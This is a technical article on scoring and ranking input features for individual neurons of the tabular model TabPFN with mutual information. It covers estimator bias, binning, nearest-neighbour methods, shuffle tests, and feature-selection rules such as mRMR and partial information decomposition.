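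Computing a score within a group can also raise it. The lecture notes give an example in which one variable is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins is 1. For a neuron, let B be a fair coin too, and let the neuron be on for circulatory patients with a normal heart rate and for other patients with a high one. Over all patients the two patterns cancel, so heart rate shares no information with the activation. Among circulatory patients alone, heart rate and the activation share one full bit. A feature–activation ranking would put heart rate last, although the neuron uses it. The within-concept score has an advantage here, but restricting the samples can also create associations that don't come from anything the neuron computes.

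### What the within-concept score leaves out

An ideal grandmother cell for circulatory patients could have an activation of 5 for every circulatory patient and 0 for everyone else. Because its activation is constant among circulatory patients, it has no entropy there for any input feature to reduce. The within-concept score is therefore zero for every feature, which leaves nothing to rank. The first step of the procedure selects neurons for being close to this ideal, but the score used in the second step is useless for a neuron that reaches it.

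Real activations are never quite constant, so in practice some features will score above zero. But mutual information doesn't depend on the size of the variation. Suppose the neuron in the example computed A = X1(1 + X2/1000). Its values would be 0, 1 and 1.001 instead of 0, 1 and 2, but every score in the table would stay the same. X2 would still top the within-concept list with a full bit, even though its effect on the activation is one thousandth the size of X1's. Rounding the activations or sorting them into wide bins would hide such a small effect, so the list can depend on a technical choice unrelated to the concept.

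A simple check is to compare the spread of the activation among positive samples with the gap between the two groups' averages. If the spread is tiny by comparison, the features that account for it are of little interest, however high their scores. Knauer and colleagues don't give these numbers for neuron 145.

A high within-concept score also doesn't show that the relation is specific to the concept. For example, if a neuron's activation rises with age in all patients and is somewhat higher in those with circulatory disease, age would top its list for circulatory disease, and probably for heart failure, depression and most other diagnoses. Calculating the same score among the negative samples, I(X;A | B=0), would reveal this with very little extra computation. A feature that scores equally high in both groups describes the neuron's general behaviour, while a high score only among the positives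 is better evidence of a relation specific to this neuron and this concept together.

### What the two TabPFN papers computed

The ConceptTracer paper describes the within-concept score. Knauer and colleagues say they ranked the features by mutual information with the activations of neuron 145 "when conditioned on the presence of ICD code I". Presence means B = 1, so this score cannot be the average over both groups.

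Knauer and Rodner's wording in the earlier paper fits more than one of the scores, but their lists are some evidence against a feature–concept score. Three of the four neurons were paired with the same concept, transport accidents, so a feature–concept score would have given all three the same list, apart from differences between the patients in each task. The three lists have no feature in common, and together they name nine, from oxygen saturation to dementia. Either the score involved the neuron, or the samples were so small that noise decided the ranking. The within-concept score is the most plausible reading, since the same researchers described it three months later. The lists cannot rule out a feature–activation score, though, because no neuron appears with two different concepts.

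Knauer and colleagues have made ConceptTracer's code public, but they don't mention a function that ranks input features when they describe the dashboard. Someone who wants a feature list for a neuron-concept pair found in the dashboard would therefore seem to need a separate calculation, and would have to choose a score for it.

The choice of variables affects whether the list for neuron 145, with arrhythmia and hypertension near the top, supports the idea that the network integrates the two inputs. Suppose for simplicity that the two conditions are independent, that each is present in half of patients, and that a patient counts as having circulatory disease if at least one is present. A neuron that is 1 for patients with circulatory disease and 0 for everyone else has integrated the two inputs perfectly. Yet both within-concept scores are zero, because the activation is always 1 among patients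 with the disease, while the feature–activation score is 0.311 bits for each input.

If the neuron instead counts the conditions, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. Among the circulatory patients, one third have both conditions and two thirds have only one, so each input gets a within-concept score of 0.252 bits. If neuron 145 integrates the two inputs, then, the list suggests that its activation varies among circulatory patients depending on which conditions they have. A neuron whose activation depended only on whether a patient had circulatory disease would not have produced this list.

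Used alone, the feature–concept score provides no information about a neuron, but it makes a better test of integration possible. The result of a calculation on X cannot share more information with B than X does, according to the data-processing inequality, which is also in the lecture notes. If neuron 145 depended only on the hypertension flag, its mutual information with the diagnosis could not exceed the flag's. A neuron that shares more information with the diagnosis than any single input does must therefore combine inputs. Both neurons in the simplified case pass this test, sharing 0.811 bits with the diagnosis, compared with 0.311 bits for either condition.

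For TabPFN, the test requires activations from unlabelled rows, because in a labelled row the outcome is also an input. Once the labelled rows are fixed, the activation in an unlabelled row depends only on the patient's own inputs. The test also requires raw mutual information, because ConceptTracer normalises its saliencies and the inequality may not hold after dividing by different entropies. A neuron that fails the test might still combine inputs, but not in a way that gives more information about this diagnosis.

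### Other uses of mutual information for single units

Researchers scored individual neurons by mutual information before the TabPFN studies, but they usually compared the neurons with something other than an input column. *Opening the black box of neural nets* (Roxlo and Reece, 2018) compared them with quantities that physicists had designed. Its networks took 19 measurements of a simulated particle collision and predicted whether the collision had produced stops, hypothetical partners of the top quark. For this search, physicists already had a variable called m_T2, which they compute from the measured momenta. Roxlo and Reece computed each hidden neuron's mutual information with such variables and divided it by the square root of the product of the two entropies, so a value of 1 would mean that the neuron and the variable each determined the other.

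A score between a neuron's activation and a human-designed formula is close to a feature–activation score, with the formula in place of a raw input. For heavy stops, Roxlo and Reece found individual neurons with large mutual information with m_T2. But the network seemed to have learned a simpler rule, which selected collisions where the missing momentum pointed away from both leptons (the electrons or muons among the products). A neuron can therefore have high mutual information with a formula without computing it.

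The researchers used mutual information to compare neurons with what physicists already knew. A feature list is supposed to show which of the 19 inputs mattered to a neuron. To find that out, they instead replaced one input at a time with a value drawn from the data and recorded how much the neuron's output changed on average.

Sparse probing scores the neuron against the concept, I(A;B), so it belongs to the first step of the procedure, choosing a neuron. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons of a language model to predict a property of the text, such as whether it was in French or was Python code. They studied more than 100 of these properties, which they call "features" but which are concepts in the terms used here, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Testing every subset of neurons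 is impractical, so researchers usually score neurons one by one, keep the top k and train the classifier on those. Gurnee and colleagues list several scoring rules already in use, including mutual information with the labels, the difference between a neuron's average activations in the two classes, and the size of its coefficient in a classifier trained on all neurons. Their own two methods started by filtering neurons on the difference in averages.

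They also explain that every score involving B depends on what we contrast the concept with. If we are looking for a neuron for politicians and the negative examples are other people's names, the classifier cannot distinguish it from a neuron for anything political, while if they are random words, it cannot distinguish it from a neuron for people in general. In the TabPFN studies, the patients without a heart failure code were emergency patients with other diagnoses, so both the feature–concept score and the neuron's saliency are relative to that group. The within-concept score avoids this problem only because it makes no contrast.

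*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats methods that match neurons to concepts as versions of one scheme that use different measures of similarity between a neuron's activation and a concept. Mutual information is one of many such measures. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) uses it for networks whose neurons either spike or do not, comparing each neuron's spikes with the class of the input image, first for all classes together and then for one class at a time. The one-class version is again I(A;B), with an on/off activation.

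More recent work often applies the same comparison to the units of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a longer one in which few units are active at once. *ESSI* (2026) uses sparse probing for image concepts. It looks for the smallest number of units, up to 64, that a classifier needs to reach 95% of its accuracy with all units. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) converts each unit's activation to on or off and compares it with human annotations. Because one concept may be split over several units, it also matches concepts with groups of units. Converting activations to on or off discards their size, which is the only information a within-concept score can use when a unit is on for every positive sample.

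Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, scores a unit against the dataset that a text came from. The paper writes this as I(X;Z), which looks like a score for an input feature, but X is the dataset label and Z is the on/off state of the unit. If the unit is on with probability p in one dataset and q in the other, and both datasets count equally, the score is

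I(X;Z) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), with m = (p + q)/2

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability p. This equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A unit that is on 80% of the time in one dataset and 20% in the other scores 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, the same as the heart-rate example at the start, which had the same probabilities.

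Counting both datasets equally is a choice that affects the result. If the first dataset instead contained the 5% of patients with some diagnosis, a neuron that was on for 80% of them and 20% of the other patients would score only 0.056 bits. The neuron's behavior in each group and its within-concept scores would be the same as with equal weighting, but its raw mutual information with the concept would be four fifths lower because the concept was rarer.

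## Estimating the score from limited data

The scores so far came from known probabilities, but a researcher has only samples, and often very few for a within-concept score. Estimation errors can put an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, because their typical size differs between a measurement such as heart rate, a count of earlier visits and a yes/no flag such as hypertension. Errors that were the same for every feature would do little harm to the ranking. Another difficulty is that the neuron's activation is continuous. Almost every sample has its own value, so we can't estimate the probability of a value by counting how often it occurs.

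Neither Knauer and Rodner nor Knauer and colleagues name the estimator they used to produce their feature lists or say how many of their patients had the concept.

### Binning and the plug-in estimate

The simplest method makes everything discrete.

1. Divide the range of the activation into intervals, called bins, and do the same for each measurement. Flags can stay as they are, as can counts with few values.
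2. For one feature at a time, count the samples in each combination of feature bin and activation bin.
3. Divide each count by the number of samples, n, to estimate its probability.
4. Put these estimates into the formula for mutual information. The result is the plug-in estimate.

Analysts often choose bins that hold equal numbers of samples, but deciding how many bins to use is harder. Bins that are too wide hide relations. Suppose temperatures are spread symmetrically around normal, and a neuron responds equally to deviations in both directions. Splitting the temperatures at the normal value then gives two groups with the same activations, so the score is zero. If the bins are too narrow, they inflate the score. When every activation bin holds a single patient, the bin identifies the patient and therefore the patient's flags, so every flag gets its maximum score, whether or not it is related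 to the neuron.

There is no general rule for finding the right width between these extremes. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, simulated 10,000 samples of a three-valued variable and a continuous one. The best bin size was about 100 samples when the continuous variable had a square-wave distribution and about 600 when it was Gaussian, although the two datasets were otherwise alike. As a precaution, researchers often use few bins and then vary the number. The brain-imaging study *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* used three bins, which left at least nine observations in each cell of the table, and found similar patterns with five, seven and nine bins.

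### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

We can write mutual information as a combination of three entropies:

I(X;A) = H(X) + H(A) − H(X,A)

where H(X,A) is the entropy of the pair. Plug-in estimates of entropy are too low on average, because chance makes the counts more uneven than the true probabilities, and an uneven distribution has less entropy. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the size of the error. The count for a category with probability p has variance np(1 − p), and to a first approximation this lowers the estimated entropy by (1 − p)/(2n) nats. Summed over K categories, the error is (K − 1)/(2n).

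If X has r bins and A has s bins, the pair has rs combinations. Its entropy is therefore the most underestimated of the three, and it enters the formula with a minus sign. The total error is

−(r − 1)/(2n) − (s − 1)/(2n) + (rs − 1)/(2n) = (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n)

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) gives this proof for any pair of discrete variables. The bias is upward and grows with the number of bins.

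Suppose that 100 patients have the concept and we sort their activations into 10 bins. A measurement with 10 bins that is unrelated to the neuron will score about 9 × 9/200 = 0.41 nats. A yes/no flag that is also unrelated will score about 1 × 9/200 = 0.05 nats. The measurement ranks far above the flag only because of the bias.

The formula understates the problem because it assumes many samples per cell, and here there are 100 cells for 100 patients. If every bin holds ten patients, we can calculate the expected score exactly by averaging over every way of pairing the two columns. It is 0.50 nats for the irrelevant measurement. For an irrelevant flag that is on for half of the patients, it is still 0.05 nats.

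### Rare flags and normalisation

A flag's score can't exceed its entropy, so a flag present in 2% of samples can score at most 0.14 bits, or 0.098 nats. Even a perfect relationship with the neuron would give it a fifth of the score that an irrelevant measurement gets in the example.

Binning the activations, with ten patients per bin, makes the problem worse. Two of the 100 patients have this flag. The plug-in score is 0.033 nats if their activations are in different bins and 0.048 nats if they share one. No other score is possible, because every bin that contains a flagged patient also contains patients without the flag. The two patients would share a bin by chance one time in eleven.

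Analysts often try to make scores comparable by normalising them, which means dividing by some function of the entropies. One version divides by the average of H(X) and H(A). Another divides by H(X) alone, so that a feature completely determined by the activation scores 1. Here are the average scores of three features that have no relation to the neuron at all, with 100 patients and ten equal activation bins:

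| Irrelevant feature | Plug-in score, in nats | Divided by the average entropy | Divided by the feature's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement with ten bins | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Flag on for 50 patients | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Flag on for 2 patients | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

Dividing by the average entropy shrinks the measurement's advantage over the common flag from about tenfold to sevenfold, but the rare flag could still score at most 0.08, even with a perfect relation. Dividing by the feature's own entropy removes this limit but moves the irrelevant rare flag to the top, because the flag's entropy is so small that a little noise is a large share of it.

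Steck (2012), in *Ranking by Dependence*, explains why normalised mutual information works in some applications and fails in others. With small datasets, dividing by the average entropy partly offsets the advantage that estimation bias gives to variables with many values. With large datasets the bias disappears but the division still applies, so these variables tend to rank too low. Normalisation therefore adjusts for differences in the maximum score, but the estimate still needs a separate correction for bias.

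Three of Knauer and Rodner's four lists include a flag for a chronic condition. If they had used plug-in scores with many bins, measurements and counts would probably have filled the lists, so they may have used few bins, a different estimator or a normalisation. If they divided each score by the feature's entropy, a rare flag such as dementia could have reached the list by chance.

### Nearest-neighbour estimates

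*Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) uses distances between samples instead of bins. Each sample can be plotted as a point, with the feature X on one axis and the activation A on the other.

1. Choose a small number k, for example 3.
2. For each sample, find its k-th nearest neighbour on the plot. The distance between two samples is the larger of their differences in X and in A. Call the distance to this neighbour d.
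3. Count the other samples whose X differs by less than d, whatever their activation, and call the number n_X. Count those whose activation differs by less than d, and call it n_A.
4. Combine the counts:

I(X;A) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(n) − average of [ψ(n_X + 1) + ψ(n_A + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If X and A are closely related, samples with similar heart rates also have similar activations, so few samples are close in only one variable. The counts are then low and the score is high. If the variables are unrelated, many samples are close in only one, which raises the counts and lowers the score.

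In simulations with several distributions, Kraskov and colleagues found, but did not prove, that the estimate averages zero for independent variables, to within statistical error. This is the method's most useful property for ranking features, because bias no longer raises the scores of irrelevant measurements. Individual estimates still scatter around zero. Kraskov and colleagues recommend a k between 2 and 4 for most purposes, but a much larger k, up to half the sample size, for testing whether two variables are independent, because it reduces the scatter.

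The distance between two values of a flag has no natural meaning, so Ross adapted the method to pairs of one discrete and one continuous variable. For each patient, we look only at patients with the same flag value and find the k-th nearest by activation. We then count how many patients of either kind are at least as near, and call this number m. In Ross's illustration, the third-nearest sample of the same kind is the sixth-nearest overall, so k = 3 and m = 6. With n_S for the number of patients who share the flag value, the score is

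I(X;A) ≈ ψ(n) + ψ(k) − average of [ψ(n_S) + ψ(m)]

If the flag is on for half of 100 patients and perfectly separates high activations from low ones, m equals k for every patient. The score is then ψ(100) − ψ(50) = 0.70 nats, close to the flag's entropy of 0.69 nats.

Counts are a problem because many patients have the same value, most often zero. *A New Mutual Information Estimator for Continuous Censored Variables* explains that the distance to the k-th neighbour can then be zero, which makes the calculation fail, and describes a variant that changes k for such samples. Kraskov and colleagues instead add a tiny amount of random noise to break the ties.

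*Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) extends nearest-neighbour methods to conditional mutual information. For the within-concept score, we apply an ordinary estimator to only the samples with the concept, so we don't need this extension.

### What scikit-learn computes

Many analysts use scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. In version 1.7.2, the code in *_mutual_info.py* selects the estimator based on the variables' types. It uses the plug-in formula when both are discrete, Ross's method when only one is, and the first of Kraskov and colleagues' two algorithms when both are continuous. The default k is 3. Before estimating, the code scales continuous columns to the same spread and adds noise of about one ten-billionth to break ties. Scores are in nats. The code replaces negative estimates with zero, so irrelevant features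 score slightly above zero on average.

By default, scikit-learn's *mutual_info_classif* treats every column of an ordinary table as continuous, including flags. According to its documentation, treating discrete variables as continuous, or the reverse, usually gives incorrect results. For a common flag, however, the mistake is nearly harmless. The two flag values are so far apart after scaling that a patient's nearest neighbours all have the same value as the patient, and the two formulas then give the same number.

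The result is different when a flag has very few cases. Suppose that two of 100 patients have the flag, and their activations are the two highest, close together and well above the rest. If the user marks the column as discrete, the formula gives about 0.10 nats, close to the ceiling of 0.098. If the user keeps the default, the score falls to about 0.02, because a flagged patient's third-nearest neighbour has to be unflagged and the flagged patients therefore add nothing to the score. If only one patient has the flag, marking the column as discrete gives exactly zero, because the code leaves out any value that occurs once.

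### Why rare concepts make everything worse

Suppose 5% of 2,000 patients have the diagnosis, and a measurement and the neuron's activation are each split into ten bins. Over all patients, the bias in their estimated mutual information is 81/4,000 ≈ 0.02 nats. Among the 100 patients with the diagnosis, it is about 0.41 nats, twenty times as large. A flag present in 2% of patients appears in 40 of the 2,000, but in only about two of the 100 with the diagnosis if the flag and the diagnosis are unrelated.

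With 20 positive patients, ten bins would hold two patients each. Any measurement would then have a plug-in score between 1.61 and 2.30 nats, regardless of the neuron's activations, and a measurement unrelated to the neuron would average 1.65. A binary flag can score at most 0.69, so every measurement would outrank every flag.

Neurons that are rarely active pose a similar problem. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* simulated brain cells that respond to a mouse's position, and the upward bias in estimated information was larger for cells that fired less. If the same holds for a neuron that is silent in most positive samples, raw scores higher than a more active neuron's are not evidence that it is more closely linked to the inputs.

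### Correcting the bias

The easiest correction, called the Miller–Madow correction, subtracts (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n) from the plug-in score. As Bâ points out, this doesn't make the estimate more variable, since the amount subtracted depends only on the bins and the sample size. But the correction works only while the formula is accurate. In the example, the irrelevant measurement still scores 0.50 − 0.41 = 0.09 nats after the correction. A common flag with a plug-in score of 0.10 nats, twice its bias, drops to 0.055 and still ranks below the irrelevant measurement.

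*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared four standard corrections on neural networks. With many samples per category, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation in the plug-in score between training runs. With few samples per category, it averaged 3.74 bits and pushed some scores as low as −3.17 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, so a negative score is a sign that there are too many bins. The other three corrections also failed when samples were sparse, but their errors were less obvious.

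Subtracting the average error also leaves its spread. According to Steck, the plug-in score of an irrelevant feature has a standard deviation of about √(d/2)/n, where d = (r − 1)(s − 1). With 100 patients this is 0.064 nats for the ten-bin measurement and 0.021 for the flag. Among many irrelevant features, the measurements will therefore reach higher corrected scores by luck. Steck proposes ranking by

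√(2nI) − √d

where I is the plug-in score in nats. An increase in this quantity means roughly the same amount of evidence for any number of bins. The flag with 0.10 nats gets √20 − 3 = 1.5, and the irrelevant measurement gets √100 − 9 = 1.0, so the order is now right. The measurement still doesn't get the zero it deserves, because d/(2n) understates its bias. In large samples √d hardly matters and the ranking follows mutual information itself.

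Two other methods estimate the correction from the data. One shuffles the feature and subtracts the average shuffled score. The other, quadratic extrapolation, estimates how the score changes with sample size and projects it to an infinite sample. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* tested both on the information that two neurons jointly carry about a stimulus. Both worked well with more than four samples per combination of stimulus value and the two neurons' bins. Extrapolation mostly left the score slightly too high and shuffling mostly left it slightly too low, so the two results gave a reasonable range for the true score. If the same rule held for one feature and one neuron, a ten-by-ten table would need 400 positive patients, and 100 would be enough for a table of about five by five.

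### Testing features by shuffling

Shuffling can also show whether a feature's score exceeds chance. The procedure for a within-concept score is:

1. Keep only the samples with the concept.
2. Shuffle the feature's column among them and leave the activations in place. This destroys any relation but keeps the feature's distribution, including its ties and rare values.
3. Compute the score with the same estimator and the same bins.
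4. Repeat this many times to get the null distribution, the scores that the feature would get by chance.
5. Take the share of scores at least as high as the real one, counting the real one among them. This is the p-value.

Because each feature has its own null distribution, the test accounts for that feature's bias and ceiling. The ten-bin measurement must score above about 0.50 nats, and the common flag above about 0.05. The flag with two cases has only two possible plug-in scores, so with ten bins its p-value can't fall below about 0.09. The data therefore can't show that this flag belongs on the list, even if it does.

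*Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* used 100 shuffles for each brain cell, subtracted the mean shuffled score to correct for bias, and counted a score as significant only if it exceeded the highest shuffled score. This test is strict for one feature, but the emergency department data have 64. If all 64 were irrelevant and independent, there would be a 47% chance that at least one would beat its 100 shuffles. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 0.05/64, or about 0.0008, which takes at least 1,279 shuffles per feature.

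Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when features are correlated, as vital signs are. Comparing each score with the highest score from each shuffle, as Knauer and colleagues did for neuron–concept pairs, is less strict. For features, we would shuffle the activations, which preserves the relations between the features. We would also need to standardise each score first, by subtracting the mean of that feature's shuffled scores and dividing by their standard deviation. Otherwise the noisiest measurements would set the threshold, and a flag whose score cannot exceed 0.098 nats could never pass.

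Shuffling single rows also assumes that the rows are independent. The original training data contained 353,150 visits by 182,588 patients, so many patients appeared more than once. Two visits by the same person have similar inputs and probably similar activations, which can make a score look more surprising than it is. Running the test on only one visit per patient avoids this.

### How stable is the top three?

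A feature can pass the test and still be on the list by luck, because the test compares its score with chance, not with the score of the feature in fourth place. Suppose two measurements have correlations of 0.30 and 0.25 with the activation. If the variables are Gaussian, the formula that Kraskov and colleagues quote, −½ ln(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, gives true scores of 0.047 and 0.032 nats. The difference of 0.015 nats is about a quarter of the standard deviation that chance alone gives a ten-bin score with 100 patients, so the order of the two features is close to random.

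Bootstrap resampling estimates how much the list depends on the particular patients. We draw as many patients as there are in the positive group, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. We then recompute all the scores and record the top three features. After several hundred repetitions, we report how often each feature was in the top three. The place of a feature listed in 95% of the resamples depends much less on the particular patients than that of a feature listed in 40%.

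The repeated patients inflate every score from a nearest-neighbour estimator. A patient's copies are at distance zero from each other in both the feature and the activation, which looks like a very close relation between the two. Drawing a smaller group without replacement, such as half of the patients, avoids copies but makes the scores noisier.

Stability alone doesn't show that a feature is relevant, because bias also persists across resamples. With plug-in scores and ten bins, an irrelevant measurement will score higher than the flag with two cases in almost every resample. Resampling is therefore useful only with scores that already account for each feature's bias and spread, such as the standardised scores.

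## Choosing the short list

Even with exact scores, the top three features may not be the three that together share the most information with the neuron, because each feature is scored on its own. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012) show in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation* that scoring features separately amounts to assuming that they are independent of each other. Hospital data don't meet that assumption, and a neuron may also respond to a combination of inputs that are each uninformative alone.

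The examples below concern only patients who have the concept, so I(X;A) here means the within-concept score.

### Features that repeat each other

The emergency department data include counts of earlier visits over overlapping periods. A patient who came in the past month also came in the past three months and in the past year, so the three counts partly repeat the same information. A ranking does not prevent this redundancy. *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection* (2025) describes the tendency to pick redundant features as a drawback of ranking by relevance alone.

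Suppose that a quarter of the patients last came within the past month, a quarter one to three months ago, a quarter three to twelve months ago, and the rest earlier or never. Three yes/no features record whether a patient came in the past month, three months and year. A fourth records very low oxygen saturation, which 5% of patients have regardless of their earlier visits. Let the neuron compute

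A = 2Q + L

where Q is 1 for a visit in the past three months and L is 1 for low oxygen.

The activation reveals both Q and L, so its entropy is 1 + 0.286 = 1.286 bits. Q scores 1 bit and L scores 0.286. The other two features affect the neuron only through their overlap with Q, but each scores 0.311 bits. The top three are the three visit features, which together share 1 bit with the neuron, the same as Q alone. A list of Q and L would account for all 1.286 bits.

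Redundancy also makes the choice of which feature to list arbitrary. Brown and colleagues consider a table in which every column has an exact copy. No single feature in it is necessary, because its copy can replace it. A list that drops the copies is shorter, but readers may conclude that the neuron tracks the three-month count in particular, when the one-month count would have been almost as informative. Which count the network uses is a causal question. It is better to keep one feature from each group of near-duplicates and name the others beside it.

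None of the four lists by Knauer and Rodner includes the same count over two different periods, which is surprising for a ranking that ignores overlap between features. Perhaps the counts overlapped less among these patients than one would expect from their names, or noise made their scores differ, but it's impossible to tell without the scores.

### Features that matter only together

The opposite problem is synergy. Suppose high heart rate (X1) and high temperature (X2) are independent, each is 1 half the time, and the neuron is on when exactly one of them is 1, a function called exclusive-or. As in the earlier example with heart rate and a diagnosis, knowing either input alone leaves the neuron equally likely to be on or off. Each feature therefore scores 0 bits, but the two together determine the activation and score 1 bit. Ranking features by their individual scores puts the only two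 that affect the neuron level with features that have no effect on it.

Most synergy is less extreme. In the earlier example of a neuron that is on when a patient has arrhythmia, hypertension or both, each condition alone scores 0.311 bits over all patients. Together they score 0.811 bits, which is 0.189 more than the sum of their separate scores.

We could score every pair or triple of features, but 64 features form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, so high scores would be more likely to occur by chance. A pair also has more combinations of values than a single feature, so its plug-in score has a larger upward bias.

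### Greedy selection by conditional mutual information

The chain rule splits the information in a list into what each feature adds to those before it:

I(X1,X2,X3;A) = I(X1;A) + I(X2;A | X1) + I(X3;A | X1,X2)

Greedy selection maximises these terms one at a time. It starts with the feature with the highest score. At each later step, it adds the feature with the highest conditional mutual information, I(X;A | S), where S is the set of features already chosen. It stops when no remaining feature provides more information.

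In the example, the procedure first picks Q, with 1 bit. Once we know Q, only low oxygen still affects the activation, so the one-month and one-year features add 0 bits and L adds 0.286 bits. The procedure then picks L and stops, because Q and L together account for all the entropy.

Greedy selection can still miss synergy. With the exclusive-or neuron, no feature scores above zero at the first step, so the procedure stops with an empty list. If X1 were already on the list, X2 would add the full bit. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) selects features greedily, with each choice depending on the values already seen for a sample. It cites a proof that, under specific assumptions about the distribution, greedy selection comes within a certain factor of the best possible result. No such factor can hold for exclusive-or, where greedy selection gets none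 of the available information. The paper did find that the greedy approach worked well on many real datasets.

The bigger practical problem is the amount of data. Conditioning on two features with ten bins each divides 100 patients into 100 groups, an average of one each. A single patient's activation has no variation to explain, so a plug-in estimate gives almost every remaining feature a score near zero. The procedure then stops for lack of patients, which can be mistaken for a lack of informative features. Brown and colleagues saw this happen with much larger samples. Greedy selection could choose only 13 features on a handwriting dataset with 6,000 training examples, and only seven on an artificial dataset with 2,000 examples, before all the others appeared equally irrelevant.

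### Minimum redundancy, maximum relevance

Peng, Long and Ding proposed a rule in 2005 that needs only pairs of variables. It is known as minimum-redundancy–maximum-relevance, or mRMR. The next feature is the one with the highest value of

I(X;A) − (1/|S|) Σ I(X;Xj)

where the sum runs over the features Xj already on the list and |S| is their number. The first term rewards information about the neuron, and the second subtracts the average overlap with the list.

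Here is how both rules handle the example after choosing Q, in bits:

| Feature | Score alone | Greedy, second pick | mRMR, second pick | mRMR, third pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit in past month | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.156 |
| Visit in past year | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.156 |
| Low oxygen | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.286 | already chosen |

At the second pick, the one-month feature scores 0.311 − 0.311 = 0, because everything it shares with the neuron it also shares with Q. Both rules choose low oxygen. At the third pick, mRMR averages the one-month feature's overlap with Q, which is 0.311, and its overlap with low oxygen, which is zero. Its score rises to 0.311 − 0.311/2 = 0.156, although it still adds nothing. An exact copy of Q would score 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 and be picked third. *Feature Selection* (2016), a survey of such methods, notes that the effect of redundancy gradually falls as the list grows.

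A more serious fault is that mRMR treats all overlap as waste. Brown and colleagues write the exact gain from a new feature as

I(X;A | S) = I(X;A) − I(X;S) + I(X;S | A)

The last term is the information that the feature shares with the list once the activation is known. mRMR leaves it out. Peng, Long and Ding claimed that their rule was equivalent to the exact one, but Brown and colleagues show that it isn't.

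Blood pressure shows the effect of the missing term. Suppose that systolic and diastolic pressure are jointly Gaussian with the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, and that a neuron's activation is the difference between them, so the two pressures together determine it completely. Each pressure alone shares only 0.076 bits with the activation, but the two share 0.737 bits with each other. After choosing one, mRMR gives the other a score of 0.076 − 0.737 = −0.661, which ranks it below a feature unrelated to the neuron that scores zero.

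Brown and colleagues found the same kind of failure on MADELON, an artificial dataset with 2,000 examples. Its relevant features have to be judged jointly, and it also contains many irrelevant decoys. The set chosen with mRMR was 82% decoys and gave an error rate of 35.8%, while the set chosen by plain mutual information ranking had no decoys and gave an error rate of 10.8%. On the handwriting data, the error rate was 2.9% with mRMR and 4.2% with plain ranking. Correcting for redundancy can therefore make a list better or much worse, depending on how the features combine.

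Two other rules restore the missing term without needing much more data. Joint mutual information averages I(X;A | Xj) over the features on the list, and conditional mutual information maximisation takes the smallest of these values. Taking the smallest works better for low oxygen and the visit features, because a copy of Q scores zero while Q is on the list. Averaging works better for exclusive-or. If the list contains X1 and an unrelated feature, X2 gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 bits from the average but 0 from the minimum. Both rules condition on only one listed feature at a time, so they miss the inputs of a neuron that computes the exclusive-or of three inputs.

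Brown and colleagues recommend joint mutual information overall because it gave the best balance of accuracy and stability under resampling. On the MADELON dataset, it selected no decoy features and had an error rate of 9.5%. When data are extremely scarce, as they are for many within-concept scores, they recommend plain ranking as a first step because it was the most stable method. A reasonable compromise is to rank the features individually, then calculate the overlap among the top ten or so and group the redundant ones.

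### Partial information decomposition

These rules choose features but don't report how much of the information is redundant or synergistic. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, attempts to measure both. It divides what two features share with a neuron into a redundant part R, unique parts U1 and U2, and a synergistic part S (now an amount of information instead of a set of features):

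I(X1;A) = R + U1

I(X2;A) = R + U2

I(X1,X2;A) = R + U1 + U2 + S

Knauer and colleagues propose this decomposition as future work for ConceptTracer, to study the association between neurons and concepts. It could show whether two neurons carry the same information about heart failure. The same equations would apply to a feature list if input features replaced the neurons and the activation replaced the concept.

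We can estimate the three quantities on the left, but there are four unknowns on the right. Mutual information fixes only the difference between synergy and redundancy:

S − R = I(X1,X2;A) − I(X1;A) − I(X2;A)

For exclusive-or, these equations have a single solution if no part can be negative. Both single scores are zero, so R, U1 and U2 are all zero and S is 1 bit. For the neuron that is on when a patient has arrhythmia or hypertension, S is 0.189 bits larger than R, but R could be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits. A single solution then requires a definition of redundancy, and researchers disagree about the definition.

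Williams and Beer defined redundancy by calculating how much information each feature provides about each value of the activation, keeping the smaller amount for each value and averaging the results. Critics object that two features can provide equal amounts of information about different things. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coins and let the neuron compute A = 2X1 + X2, so A determines both. Each feature provides 1 bit about every value of the activation, so the definition gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. But X1 and X2 share no information, and most people would say that each contributes its own bit.

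In 2014, Nils Bertschinger and colleagues published a definition that gives that answer. They define the unique information of X1 as the smallest value of I(X1;A | X2) across all joint distributions that preserve the relation between X1 and A and the relation between X2 and A. For the neuron that records both coins, this definition gives each feature 1 bit of unique information, with no redundancy or synergy.

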